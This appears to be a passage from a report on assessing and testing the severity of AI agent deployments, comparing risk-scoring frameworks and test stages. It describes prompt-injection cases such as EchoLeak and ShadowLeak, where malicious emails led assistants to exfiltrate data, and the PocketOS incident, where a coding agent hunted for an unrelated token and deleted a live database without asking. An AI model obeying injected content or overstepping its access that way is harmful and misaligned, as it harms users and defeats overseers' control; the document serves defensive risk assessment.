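Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone using prompt injection to take data from an AI system in production. That claim seems too strong, because Willison lists a dozen similar flaws in other products from 2023 and 2024. *Trust No AI* (2024) also describes an earlier flaw in Copilot itself, discovered in February 2024. A malicious email made Copilot search the inbox and put what it found into a link, which the user still had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, and within six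 months Aim Security had found an attack that needed no click.

EchoLeak probably harmed nobody. Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. Severity scores rate what an attacker could have done, and EchoLeak's varied. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

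### What two of the three can still do

Removing one property blocks this kind of attack, but each remaining pair allows other harms.

An agent that reads untrusted content and private data, but can't send or change anything, can still mislead its user. In the earlier test with a fake marketing email, the user missed a contract deadline because the assistant left it out of a summary. The invoice reader could show the clerk a thief's bank details, and the clerk could then make the payment by hand. Meta accepts that its rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answers, which it considers a less serious consequence of prompt injection.

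If an agent has sensitive access and can make changes, but reads nothing from strangers, its own mistakes are the main danger. One of Meta's examples of an acceptable design is a "high-velocity internal coder", which writes and runs code on live systems with little human intervention and filters out material from untrusted authors. The filter wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the wrong database. Meta says that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that companies still need least privilege.

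The third pair combines untrusted content with the power to act, without sensitive access. Meta's diagram originally labelled each pair "safe". Willison objected that an agent with this pair could still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent without sensitive access can't act on any system that matters to its user's security. Meta nevertheless changed the label to "lower risk".

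Ayzenberg's reply protects the user but not necessarily anyone else. Meta's example of this pair is a research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms. A malicious page might cause it to send hundreds of fake orders to a small shop, and the user would lose nothing.

### Broad tools and fast payments

Broad tools and speed can each increase a loss without the other. Suppose the payments agent makes only wrong payments for 20 minutes, each of $2,000. With narrow tools, it can pay only the accounts on file, so the money goes to genuine suppliers. Most of them return it, and the company fails to recover 10%. With broad tools, the agent can pay any account, and the company fails to recover 70%. These figures are invented, and the losses follow from the estimate in the previous section.

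| Speed | Loss with narrow tools | Loss with broad tools | Extra loss from broad tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 payment a minute | $4,000 | $28,000 | $24,000 |
| 30 payments a minute | $120,000 | $840,000 | $720,000 |

Broad tools add $24,000 to the company's loss at the slow speed and $720,000 at the fast one, so the two features reinforce each other in dollar terms. Their effects are independent as ratios, because broad tools multiply the loss by seven at either speed and the faster speed multiplies it by 30 with either set of tools. Together they multiply it by 210.

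Assessing the features one at a time would miss most of the danger. The slow agent with narrow tools has a loss of $4,000. Broad tools alone add $24,000 and speed alone adds $116,000, which together would bring the loss to $144,000. The loss for an agent with both features is $840,000, and the additional $696,000 arises only when the two are combined.

The same arithmetic makes the second fix worth much less than the first. Slowing the fast, broad agent to one payment a minute saves $812,000, and narrowing its tools after that saves only another $24,000. If narrow tools would create a lot of work for the clerk, the company might reasonably stop after slowing the agent down.

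The ratios stay independent only if speed doesn't affect how much the company recovers, and in practice it might. Staff could phone 20 suppliers in an afternoon, but not 600. If the fast agent's unrecovered share with narrow tools rose to 40% as a result, its loss would be $480,000, and broad tools would multiply that loss by 1.75 instead of seven.

There is little direct evidence of how strongly features multiply each other's effects in real agents. Measuring this for two features would require testing an agent with neither, with each one alone and with both. The experiments described in earlier sections mostly change one feature at a time. Yu and colleagues gave models a transfer tool or withheld it, Yang and colleagues compared memory systems, and Kim and colleagues rearranged groups of agents but kept their tools the same. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend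 testing agents at different levels of autonomy, with different tools, and with and without other agents present. Changing these one at a time would still miss effects that depend on a combination of features, such as the $696,000 above.

Testing every combination of the six features is a lot of work, since there are 64 even with just two settings for each feature. Some features are also hard to change separately. The IMDA notes that one agent can call another as a tool, so adding a specialist agent both lengthens the chain and gives the first agent a new tool.

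### Memory and shared accounts in a chain

Memory and a shared account can make a loss much harder to stop or explain, even when they had no part in causing it. Suppose the furniture company uses the chain of five agents described earlier. A thief uses the timber supplier's hacked email account to send a false bank account number. The reader passes the number on, and the payer sends $4,200 to the thief. This could happen even if the agents had no memory and each had its own identity.

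The false account number disappears at the end of the day's work unless the agents keep notes. If they do, the reader may note the supplier's "new" account, and the payer may note that it paid this account without any problem. The two notes seem to confirm each other, although both came from the same email. When the supplier complains, the clerk finds and deletes the reader's note but misses the payer's, so the payer sends another $4,200 to the thief when the next invoice arrives. A single agent with one memory would have been easier to clean up.

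Memory can also make Meta's rule ineffective, because the rule applies to an agent's properties within one session. The company using the agent might have one session read email, with no access to the bank, and another make payments, with no access to email. Each session would follow the rule. But if the first session saves the thief's account number and the second uses it, the attack still succeeds. Meta advises designers to break the whole path from untrusted input to harmful action. By that principle, the company using the agent should also treat a note based on a stranger's email as untrusted.

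If all five agents share an account, the bank's record of a wrong payment won't show which of them made the mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case in which several agents work together to approve payments. Each handles only part of the job and the logs are fragmented, so it is hard to work out which agent or design choice caused an error.

This can delay the response. If checking an agent takes two hours and staff check the five in random order, they will need six hours on average to find the faulty one. A log identifying the faulty agent would reduce this to two hours. Meanwhile, the company has to stop all five agents or risk more wrong payments. Stopping them would do the furniture company little harm, because its suppliers can wait a day. A hospital that uses agents to order medicines would have a harder choice.

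Other agents may also trust a familiar identity too much. In the agencies' procurement scenario, other agents had come to rely on the procurement agent's output before an attacker took over one of its tools. They then received the attacker's decisions under the procurement agent's identity.

A theft can also go unnoticed because of where the agent runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user connected it to Gmail. A malicious email could make the agent look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's website. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the outgoing request might never appear in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and the case isn't evidence that anyone used it against real victims.

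### The PocketOS deletion

According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a single command, which took nine seconds to delete the live data and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

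PocketOS had to use a backup that was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these businesses rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

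Crane and Railway agree that the token could delete the database. Crane, who had created it to manage web addresses, says that Railway gave every token full powers. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but admits that the company didn't make the choice clear.

The next table takes away one feature at a time and leaves the others as they were.

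| Feature | Change | Likely effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person must approve the deletion | Prevents it, if the person checks which volume the agent will delete |
| Tools | The agent can't send deletion commands to Railway | Prevents it |
| Identity | The token works only for web addresses | Prevents it, unless the agent finds a stronger token |
| Memory | The agent keeps nothing between sessions | None, as neither account says that stored notes played a part |
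| Chain of agents | The agent works alone | None, as it apparently already did |
| Speed | The agent works ten times more slowly | Almost none, as one command did all the damage |

Autonomy, tools and identity were therefore harmful only in combination, which helps explain why the companies could blame different things and all be partly right. Crane blamed Cursor for letting the agent act and Railway for the token's powers. Abdelwahab pointed to the agent's decision and the broad token, but accepted that Railway's design had made both more dangerous. Fixing any one of these problems would probably have saved the database.

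Approval is the least certain of the three fixes. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, so a reviewer would have had to look up the volume to learn that it held live data. Most of Anthropic's testers approved commands that were much more obviously dangerous. Written rules didn't help either. The agent later quoted a rule against destructive commands the user hadn't requested, but that rule covered Git, a program for tracking changes to code, not storage.

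A delay would have been more reliable, because PocketOS could then have reversed the agent's deletion. Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but deletions made through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

Railway's design also prolonged the outage. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps disaster backups elsewhere, but that the deletion command made the backups look unavailable. PocketOS did not know for more than a day whether anyone could recover its data.

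The trifecta would not have flagged this agent, because the accounts describe no attacker and no untrusted content. Meta's rule would also have allowed the agent, which had sensitive access and could make changes, much like Meta's internal coder.

These accounts come from two companies with reputations to protect, and Crane had already contacted lawyers. The agent's explanation, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, is weak evidence of what led to the command, because the model wrote it afterwards, when asked. The case also doesn't show that the danger is unique to AI, since a badly written script with the same token could have deleted the same volume. But nobody at PocketOS had written a script to do this. The agent chose the deletion, looked for a token and used it without asking. In a static deployment, the model could only have suggested deleting the volume, and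 an engineer would have had the chance to check what was in it.

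## Scoring severity from the design

Before switching an agent on, a company can estimate much of the harm it could do, because the harm depends on what the agent is able to do. Several groups have published formulas that turn such an assessment into a score or a tier, but the formulas can disagree completely. For example, if a clerk approves everything the payments agent does, one formula puts the agent in its lowest tier and another can put it in its highest.

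### An inventory of actions

The assessment starts with a list of every action the agent can take, which should be based on its permissions rather than its intended job. PocketOS's founder created a token to manage web addresses, but the token could also delete a database, which a list of its intended uses would have left out.

A list of tools isn't enough either. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) point out in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* that many tools do the same thing, while a single connection to GitHub, a code-storage site, lets an agent both read proposed changes and submit its own. They prefer to list capabilities, such as making business transactions or managing files, partly because people without technical training can understand them.

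For each action, the company writes down the worst credible effect, meaning the worst outcome that someone can trace step by step from the agent's actual permissions. If nothing limits the payments agent's spending, that effect is emptying the $5 million account. A daily cap of $200,000 reduces it to losing $600,000 over a three-day weekend.

GovTech Singapore's *Risks of agentic systems* describes three ways an agent can fail, which help in identifying such effects. The agent can make a mistake, an outsider can manipulate it, or one of its tools can malfunction. When the agent releases a payment, it might enter $42,000 instead of $4,200, pay a thief's invoice, or pay twice because the bank's confirmation got lost.

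| Action | Worst credible effect | Can anyone undo it? | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | The agent follows a stranger's instructions | It depends on what the agent does next | Everything the agent can do |
| Match an invoice to an order | The agent accepts a false invoice | Yes, until it pays | One payment |
| Edit a supplier's record | Payments go to a thief | The edit, yes, but perhaps not the payments | Every later payment to that supplier |
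| Release a payment | The agent empties the account | Only if the bank can recover the money | $5 million, and everyone the company then can't pay |
| Write the clerk's daily list | The list omits a wrong payment | Yes, once someone notices | Every loss that continues in the meantime |

This table treats each action separately, so it misses harmful sequences such as the $38,000 theft. The IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping an agent's workflows to see where untrusted data could go. Tracing the thief's email would show a path from the mailbox to the supplier's record and then to the bank.

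### Impact and likelihood

The IMDA lists five factors that affect impact, its word for severity: how much error the use case can tolerate, access to sensitive data, access to external systems, the scope of the agent's actions, and whether anyone can reverse them. It also lists five that affect likelihood: autonomy, the complexity of the task, access to external systems, reliance on an outside provider, and the complexity of the whole system.

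Keeping the two lists apart helps a company see whether a safeguard reduces the impact of a fault or its likelihood. For the payments agent, a $200,000 cap only reduces the impact, and a careful clerk only makes wrong payments less likely. The IMDA gives no scales or weights, so two assessors could agree on every factor and still disagree about the overall risk.

Dayos used its three questions, about severity, reversibility and human review, to sort its IT requests into three groups.

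| Share of requests | Examples | Dayos's assessment | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Low severity, fully reversible | Resolve them with the user, without an engineer |
| 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, diagnosis of failed connections | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Changes to live software, security or permissions | High severity, hard to reverse | Nothing |

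Dayos assessed the request before deciding how much autonomy to allow. This order is sensible because autonomy is usually easier to change than the consequences of a mistake.

Some of its judgements are questionable, though. If the agent resets a password for a thief posing as an employee, an engineer can reset it again, but the thief may already have copied files. The agent asks the user to confirm each solution, but here the user is the thief, and the audit every two weeks might come too late. It is also unclear why an access request is rated low in severity and a permission change high, since granting access usually means changing a permission.

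Dayos says the agent let it retire its old ticketing system and save $121,000 a year on licences. Dayos reports no error or loss rates, so the case shows how a company can sort actions but not whether Dayos sorted them correctly.

### Narayanan and Nagaraj's score

Narayanan and Nagaraj combine three numbers into a single score:

$$R = 0.6(I \times A) + 0.4T.$$

*I* is the impact of a wrong output, scored from 1 to 10. An agent that only retrieves information gets 1, one that advises a human decision-maker gets 5, and one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation gets 10.

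*A* is autonomy, scored from 1 to 5. At 1, a person approves every action. At 2, actions go ahead unless a person intervenes in time. At 3, a person reviews the logs daily, and at 4, the agent refers only exceptions to a person. At 5, nobody reviews individual actions.

*T* is the total weight of the agent's tools, capped at 20. For the payments agent, *T* is 9 if the mailbox counts as an external source.

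| Tool | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Read purchase orders | Read-only, internal | 0.5 |
| Read the mailbox | Read-only, external | 1.0 |
| Edit supplier records | Write, reversible | 2.5 |
| Release payments | Write, irreversible | 5.0 |

The highest possible score is 38. An agent enters the middle tier at 15.2 (40% of the maximum) and the top tier at 28.5 (75%). Narayanan and Nagaraj label the riskiest tier "1", while some other methods label it "3", so comparisons between methods are safer with tier names than with numbers.

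| Version of the payments agent | *I* | *A* | *T* | *R* | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk approves every action | 5 | 1 | 9 | 6.6 | Lowest |
| The clerk reviews the log every day | 10 | 3 | 9 | 21.6 | Middle |
| The clerk sees only exceptions | 10 | 4 | 9 | 27.6 | Middle |
| Nobody reviews individual actions | 10 | 5 | 9 | 33.6 | Top |

The order is reasonable, but the size of the differences is hard to justify. Approval lowers the score twice, because the impact scale already takes human oversight into account. The agent has the same bank account in every version, yet its impact score falls from 10 to 5 when the clerk makes the final decision.

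Leaving impact at 10 would raise the approved version's score only to 9.6. An agent whose every action needs approval always stays in the lowest tier, because even with the maximum impact and the heaviest set of tools it scores only 14 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20). The same formula caps the score at 26 for an agent whose log someone reads daily, so that agent never reaches the top tier, although a stolen payment may be gone by the time anyone reads the log.

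This gives a lot of credit to human approval, which may not work. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, and an agent gets the same score whether its clerk checks carefully or approves by habit. Narayanan and Nagaraj also require prompt-injection tests for agents in the top tier but only checks on the pattern of outputs in the lowest. The payments agent with human approval could therefore go into service without anyone testing whether a false invoice can mislead it.

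Tools have much less effect on the score. A single irreversible tool adds 0.4 × 5, or two points out of 38. If the version that refers only exceptions to the clerk could no longer release payments, and an assessor changed no other numbers, its score would fall only from 27.6 to 25.6. An assessor would presumably lower the impact too, so in practice most of the danger of a payment tool has to be counted in the assessor's judgement of impact.

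Narayanan and Nagaraj are right to limit the weight of tools, because otherwise an agent could score high just by having many of them. One agent in their simulated inventory has 60 read-only tools and little else. Simply adding up the tool weights would give it a score of 32, but their formula gives it 9.2, which leaves it in the lowest tier.

They prove that tools, which contribute at most eight points, can't lift an agent out of the lowest tier if the rest of its score is close to zero. This is narrower than their claim to have proved that the breadth of an agent's tools alone can never lift its tier. Tools can lift an agent that is already near a boundary, and in the 17-agent inventory they lift seven agents into a higher tier. The payments agent, at 27.6, needs only one more reversible writing tool, such as one that drafts emails, to reach 28.6 and enter the top tier.

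Multiplying impact by autonomy also assumes that the numbers on each scale are proportional. *A* quadruples when full approval is replaced by approval of exceptions only. But in the earlier example, removing a careful clerk's approval made wrong payments ten times as frequent, while removing a careless clerk's made them only about 1.1 times as frequent, so no single multiplier fits both.

The 0.6 and 0.4 are design choices too. If they were 0.8 and 0.2, and the top tier still started at 75% of the maximum (now 33 out of 44), the agent that scored 27.6 would score 33.8 and move into the top tier.

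### TrustX's highest-score rule

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in July 2026, has an assessor score an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. The dimensions include autonomy, the authority to act, reversibility, blast radius, data sensitivity and persistence (how long the agent keeps information). An agent is high-risk if it scores a 3 on any dimension or is at the highest of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels.

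Under this rule, every version of the payments agent is high-risk if an assessor gives irreversible payment a 3. The clerk's approval may reduce the autonomy score to 1, but it doesn't make a payment easier to recover.

TrustX argues for the rule on the grounds that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. In one of its examples, an advisory system that uses regulated data averages only 1.42 but is high-risk because it gets a 3 for data sensitivity. This is a more convincing way to judge severity than an average, because adding harmless tools to the payments agent wouldn't make a stolen $38,000 any easier to get back.

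TrustX also uses an average that is meant to separate medium-risk agents from low-risk ones, but it never changes an agent's tier. An agent is medium-risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. An agent that scores 1 on everything averages 1, so reaching 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and a 2 already makes the agent medium-risk and a 3 makes it high-risk.

Without a working average, the tiers don't separate agents very well. An agent with one 2 and eleven 1s gets the same tier as an agent with twelve 2s. An agent must score 1 on every dimension to be low-risk, and none of TrustX's seven sample agents does. Its sample coding assistant, which only suggests code for a programmer to accept, comes out as medium-risk.

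So does its sample transaction agent, even though TrustX says such agents make purchases and payments. The sample gets a 1 for reversibility and a 1 for its authority to act, although the rubric reserves a 3 for "full transaction execution authority". An assessor who copied those scores would call the payments agent medium-risk, while one who followed the rubric would probably call it high-risk. TrustX acknowledges that the scoring is subjective, and under its rule a single score can decide the result.

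TrustX considers the objection that its rule could discourage useful products, and replies that finding serious risks early helps products last. The rule also gives little credit for safeguards. A payments agent with a daily cap of $100 could get the same tier as one that can spend $5 million, because neither can reverse a payment. A company with 20 high-risk agents would need another way to decide which to fix first.

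### Scoring actions, capabilities and flaws

An agent can do harmless and dangerous things in the same minute, so a score for the whole agent hides a lot. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score each action separately. A language model suggests the relevant dimensions and scores the action on each from 0 to 1, and a person can revise the results. For an action in a single context, the overall score is a weighted average:

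$$\gamma = 100 \times \frac{\sum_d u_d s_d}{\sum_d u_d}.$$

Here *s* is the score on dimension *d* and *u* is that dimension's weight. In the sample settings, software approves an action automatically if it scores below 30, applies safeguards if it scores from 30 up to 60, and refers it to a person if it scores 60 or more.

An average can hide a serious problem. Suppose a payment scores 1 for irreversibility and 0.1 on each of four other dimensions, all weighted equally. Its overall score is 28 out of 100, so software using only the sample thresholds would approve it. Satta Chiris and Mishra also measure how concentrated the risk is, which comes to 72 out of 100 here. They recommend a targeted review when a low average conceals a few high scores.

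AURA's scores can reflect details that a score for the whole agent can't, such as a new bank account on one invoice. But this depends on a language model flagging the detail as important, and the invoice that misled the agent may also mislead the model. Satta Chiris and Mishra discuss the weaknesses of language models as judges of risk, which is partly why they include human review.

In Khoo and colleagues' framework, from Singapore's government technology agency, an assessor starts with an agent's capabilities and looks up the risks that go with each. The assessor then rates every risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. A risk needs safeguards only if both scores meet the minimums set by the organisation.

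In the first worked example, a research agent has 38 applicable risks. The organisation keeps only those scoring at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 risks and 17 safeguards. A coding agent has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 remain under a stricter policy. The register published with the paper lists only 46 risks in total, so the examples probably used a different version.

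Separate minimums can exclude rare disasters. A $5 million loss that happens once every 50 years costs $100,000 a year on average, while a $20,000 loss that happens three times a year costs $60,000. The organisation in the first example would probably act on the smaller average loss and ignore the larger one, because an event that happens once in 50 years wouldn't reach the minimum likelihood score of 4.

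The coding example also shows how a score can depend on an untested assumption. Khoo and colleagues give the deletion of files or databases an impact of only 3, because the agent works in a staging environment and not on live systems. PocketOS's agent was also working in staging when it deleted the live database. The impact score should reflect every system an agent's credentials can reach, including those outside its task.

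The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, scores individual flaws. It builds on CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws. According to Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*, it adds a score for how much autonomy, memory and the use of several agents amplify the flaw. AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) also lists tool use and changing identities among the factors. The latest announced version, v0.8, came out in March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

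AIVSS is structured like the test for added exposure, because it starts with a flaw and scores how much worse an agent makes it. It suits a problem like EchoLeak, where a security team has found a specific weakness. It is less suited to a payments agent that misreads invoices, since there may be no security flaw to score.

### What the methods count

The next table compares the methods on the six features of agent deployment. "Optional" means that an assessor can add the feature but doesn't have to.

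| Method | Autonomy | Tools | Identity | Memory | Chain of agents | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's factors | Yes | Yes | No | Only with sensitive data | Yes | No |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj's score | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| TrustX's rule | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Satta Chiris and Mishra's AURA | Yes | Yes | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Khoo and colleagues' framework | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
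| OWASP's AIVSS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |

Some of the features missing from the scores appear elsewhere in the same works. The IMDA discusses speed as a general risk of agents and treats identity as something to design after the assessment. Narayanan and Nagaraj use their dependency graph to address chains of agents. A company that used only the score from each work would miss these features.

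Speed has the least coverage. Khoo and colleagues' register comes closest by including the delayed detection of failures. In the earlier comparison, the payments agent's losses ranged from $4,000 to $840,000, depending on whether its tool was narrow or broad and whether it made one or 30 payments a minute. Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula could give all four designs the same score, because it has no term for speed and gives a tool that can pay only the accounts on file the same weight as one that can pay anyone. An assessor could lower the impact score for the safer designs, but the scale gives examples only for scores of 1, 5 and 10.

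The earlier estimate of the dollar loss shows these differences immediately. Its inputs are uncertain, but the company could check and correct them more easily than an impact score of 7.

### Evidence that the scores work

None of these works tests whether agents with higher scores later cause larger losses. Narayanan and Nagaraj used a simulated inventory, and TrustX scored hypothetical agents. Satta Chiris and Mishra give one sample case, an agent that fills in web forms, but don't measure results. Khoo and colleagues say their framework has had "no empirical evaluation yet".

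Such a test would be difficult because serious losses are rare. Suppose 2% of agents in the top tier and 1% in the middle tier have a serious loss each year. Researchers would need to follow about 2,300 agents in each tier for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Companies would also have to report their losses, which many would prefer to keep private.

If companies put stricter controls on agents with high scores, those agents might lose no more money than the others. The scores would then look useless even though they had helped companies put controls where they were needed. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing agents that have different scores but the same controls, if they could find enough of them.

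Checking whether assessors agree would be much easier. A company could ask five people to score the payments agent separately, using the same documents. If some gave reversibility a 1 and others a 3, the company would know not to rely on the tier. Such disagreement is possible even with the established way of rating flaws, under which EchoLeak received two different scores. Agreement wouldn't prove the score right, since all five people could forget the same permission.

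Applying the methods to past incidents would also take little effort, but hindsight makes it unreliable. Anyone who knows what happened at PocketOS will give its agent a 3 for reversibility. An assessor the day before the incident might have seen only a routine task in a test environment and a token for managing web addresses, and scored it differently.

### Ranking, gating or discussion

A company can use scores to rank its agents, to decide which ones to deploy, or to start a discussion about their design. The existing evidence doesn't support relying on a total score to decide on deployment.

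Ranking agents requires the least accuracy. If the company has 40 agents and time to review five this month, even a rough score is probably better than choosing at random. The company should still review a few low-scoring agents, in case the scores don't reflect something such as a shared account.

A gate is a rule that stops an agent from running, or from taking an action, until it meets a condition. When a gate is based on a total score, people have an incentive to adjust the total. Suppose the payments agent reaches 28.6 after the company adds the email-drafting tool, and its owner wants to avoid the tests required in the top tier. The owner could combine the tools for editing records and releasing payments into one irreversible tool. That would reduce *T* by 2.5 and the score by one point to 27.6, returning the agent to the middle tier without removing any of its powers.

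A company can't wait for years of loss data before deciding whether to let an agent spend money, so there is still a case for gating. But the gate can apply to a particular action instead of a total, as it did when Dayos kept its agent away from changes to live software. For the payments agent, the answers to Dayos's three questions suggest different rules for different actions.

- **Matching invoices** does little harm by itself and is easy to correct, so the agent can do it alone.
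- **Changing bank details** can do lasting harm but is rare enough for the clerk to handle.
- **Releasing payments** is hard to undo but too frequent for the clerk to approve every one. The agent could pay accounts on file up to the daily cap and leave the rest for approval.

The company can put these rules into software without agreeing whether the agent's overall score is 27.6 or 28.6. It could still add safeguards because of a score, but it shouldn't remove one because the score is low.

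Scores are also useful when people disagree about them. If the finance manager gives reversibility a 1 and the clerk gives it a 3, one of them may be assuming that the bank can recall a payment. The company can ask the bank how long it has to report a wrong payment and how often the bank gets the money back.

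## Testing severity before production

An inventory of permissions shows the worst an agent could do, and testing gives some idea of how often that would happen. The furniture company could test its payments agent in five stages, each closer to real work than the last. Some scoring methods require less testing for agents in lower tiers, but an agent that can move money should probably go through all five stages.

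| Stage | Autonomy | Tools | Identity | Memory | Chain of agents | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | Yes | Choice of tool only | No | If someone loads one | Yes | No |
| Sandbox with copied systems | Yes | Yes, on copies | Test accounts only | If someone copies one | Yes | The agent's pace only |
| Injected faults | Yes | Yes, on copies | Withdrawn permissions | False notes | One agent's errors | Yes, with a shutdown drill |
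| Shadow running | Proposals only | Reading only | Read permissions only | Yes | Partly | No |
| Limited release | Yes | Up to the caps | Yes | Recent notes only | Yes | Yes, up to the caps |

### Simulated tools

In the cheapest stage, software simulates replies from the mailbox, the supplier database and the bank. The company can run thousands of invoices overnight and see which tools the agent chooses, whether it asks for approval, and what several agents tell each other. This reveals little about identity risks, because a simulated bank accepts every call unless someone also writes its permission checks. It also doesn't test how quickly people respond, since nobody has to stop anything.

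The realism of a simulation can greatly change the result. *SayDo* (2026) compares how six models handle the same hazards in chat and when controlling a robot. In five of its hazardous tasks, the models chose an unsafe action in 10% of 300 episodes when discussing an imagined situation in chat, 28% when writing a plan, and 35% when controlling a simulated robot step by step.

A robot is very different from a payments agent, but the result agrees with the earlier experiments in which models refused in text and then acted through tools. Asking a model what it would do with a fraudulent invoice is therefore a poor substitute for testing it with the invoice and a payment tool.

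### A sandbox with copied systems

In a sandbox, the agent works on a copy of the supplier records, an old mailbox and a test version of the bank's system. It can edit records and make payments, and the company can check afterwards what changed.

That check has to cover whether the agent worked safely, as well as whether it finished. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) added hazards to the environment in tasks for computer-use agents, while leaving the instructions unchanged and always keeping a safe way to finish. The agent completed all 45 tasks, but 17 of them unsafely. The best automatic guard reduced the unsafe completions only to 15.

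The company should also include tasks that the agent ought to refuse. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), leading models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of cases that had a safe route to the goal, and in 26.8% to 40.0% of cases that had none. All 20 models in the test did worse without a safe route. For the payments agent, such a case might be an instruction to clear the mailbox by 5 p.m. when one invoice is for goods the company never ordered.

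A sandbox can test identity risks to some extent. In a case study from the IMDA, the consultancy Knovel Engineering logged in to a property company's agent through seven accounts with different permissions. Knovel asked indirect questions about data outside each account's limits and compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts.

But test accounts can't show that a live credential grants too much access. PocketOS's agent used a real token that it found in an unrelated file. Before copying its files into the sandbox, the furniture company could replace every real credential with a harmless decoy and record whether the agent tries to use one.

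### Testing with a used memory

The company can also use the sandbox to see how the agent behaves after months of work. It could replay the last six months of invoices, about 6,000, in date order and let the agent take notes as usual. Then it could run the same tests with an empty memory, with the memory from the replay, and with that memory plus a few false notes. A difference between the first two results would show how the notes had changed the agent's behaviour.

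The replay has to be full size, because a small one may not trigger compaction (Summer Yue's test inbox probably didn't). It is also worth repeating, because the agent may save different notes each time.

A test result becomes less reliable as the agent changes. The IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes, such as a model update or a modified tool, call for a new review. The company could add memory growth to that list and repeat the tests every 1,000 new notes, for example.

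### Injected faults and a shutdown drill

Some dangerous situations are too rare to wait for, so the company can create them in the sandbox. The table gives one fault for each feature.

| Feature | Fault to inject | Harm to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Nobody answers an approval request | The agent goes ahead anyway |
| Tools | The bank's confirmation gets lost | The agent pays twice |
| Identity | The company withdraws a permission during a run | The agent looks for another credential |
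| Memory | A note contains a thief's account number | The agent pays the thief |
| Chain of agents | The reader passes on $42,000 instead of $4,200 | The payer accepts it |
| Speed | The agent loses its record of paid invoices | It keeps paying until someone stops it |

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models while injecting faults, such as failed logins and broken tool calls, with a probability of 20%. Most models coped well. But the researchers measured how much of their accuracy the agents kept, so the result mainly shows that agents can still finish their work when faults occur. The company would also need to check what the agent damaged along the way.

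The last fault in the table can serve as a shutdown drill. Someone starts it on the test copy without telling the clerk when, and times how long staff take to notice, decide and stop the agent. The drill ends only when no payments are waiting at the test bank and the agent's credentials no longer work. The clerk should watch the same screens as on a normal day, or the drill won't give a realistic detection time.

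The company should repeat the drill on a weekend. If staff need 20 minutes to stop an agent on a Tuesday and 50 on a Saturday, an agent that wrongly pays out $60,000 a minute would lose $1.2 million in the first case and $3 million in the second. That result would be a good reason to set a lower spending cap for weekends.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent reads the real mailbox and records, but software logs the agent's proposed changes and payments instead of carrying them out. The clerk pays the bills as before, and the company compares the agent's decisions with the clerk's. A month of this tests the agent on 1,000 real invoices, including blurred scans and strange layouts that nobody would think to invent. The agent also builds up a memory from real work. When the agent and the clerk disagree, someone has to work out which was right, because the clerk makes mistakes too.

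The main weakness is that the agent's actions have no consequences. In the $38,000 theft, the agent would propose changing the supplier's bank details, and software would record the proposal without making the change. The right account would still be on file when the genuine invoice arrived a week later, so the agent would propose a correct payment. The log would contain a questionable edit but no theft. The company could reveal the theft by applying the agent's edits to a private copy of the records, but it wouldn't learn how the bank or the supplier would react.

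Shadow running still carries some risk, because an agent with real read access can leak data when it looks something up on an outside website. Software has to hold back those requests as well as the payments.

### A limited release

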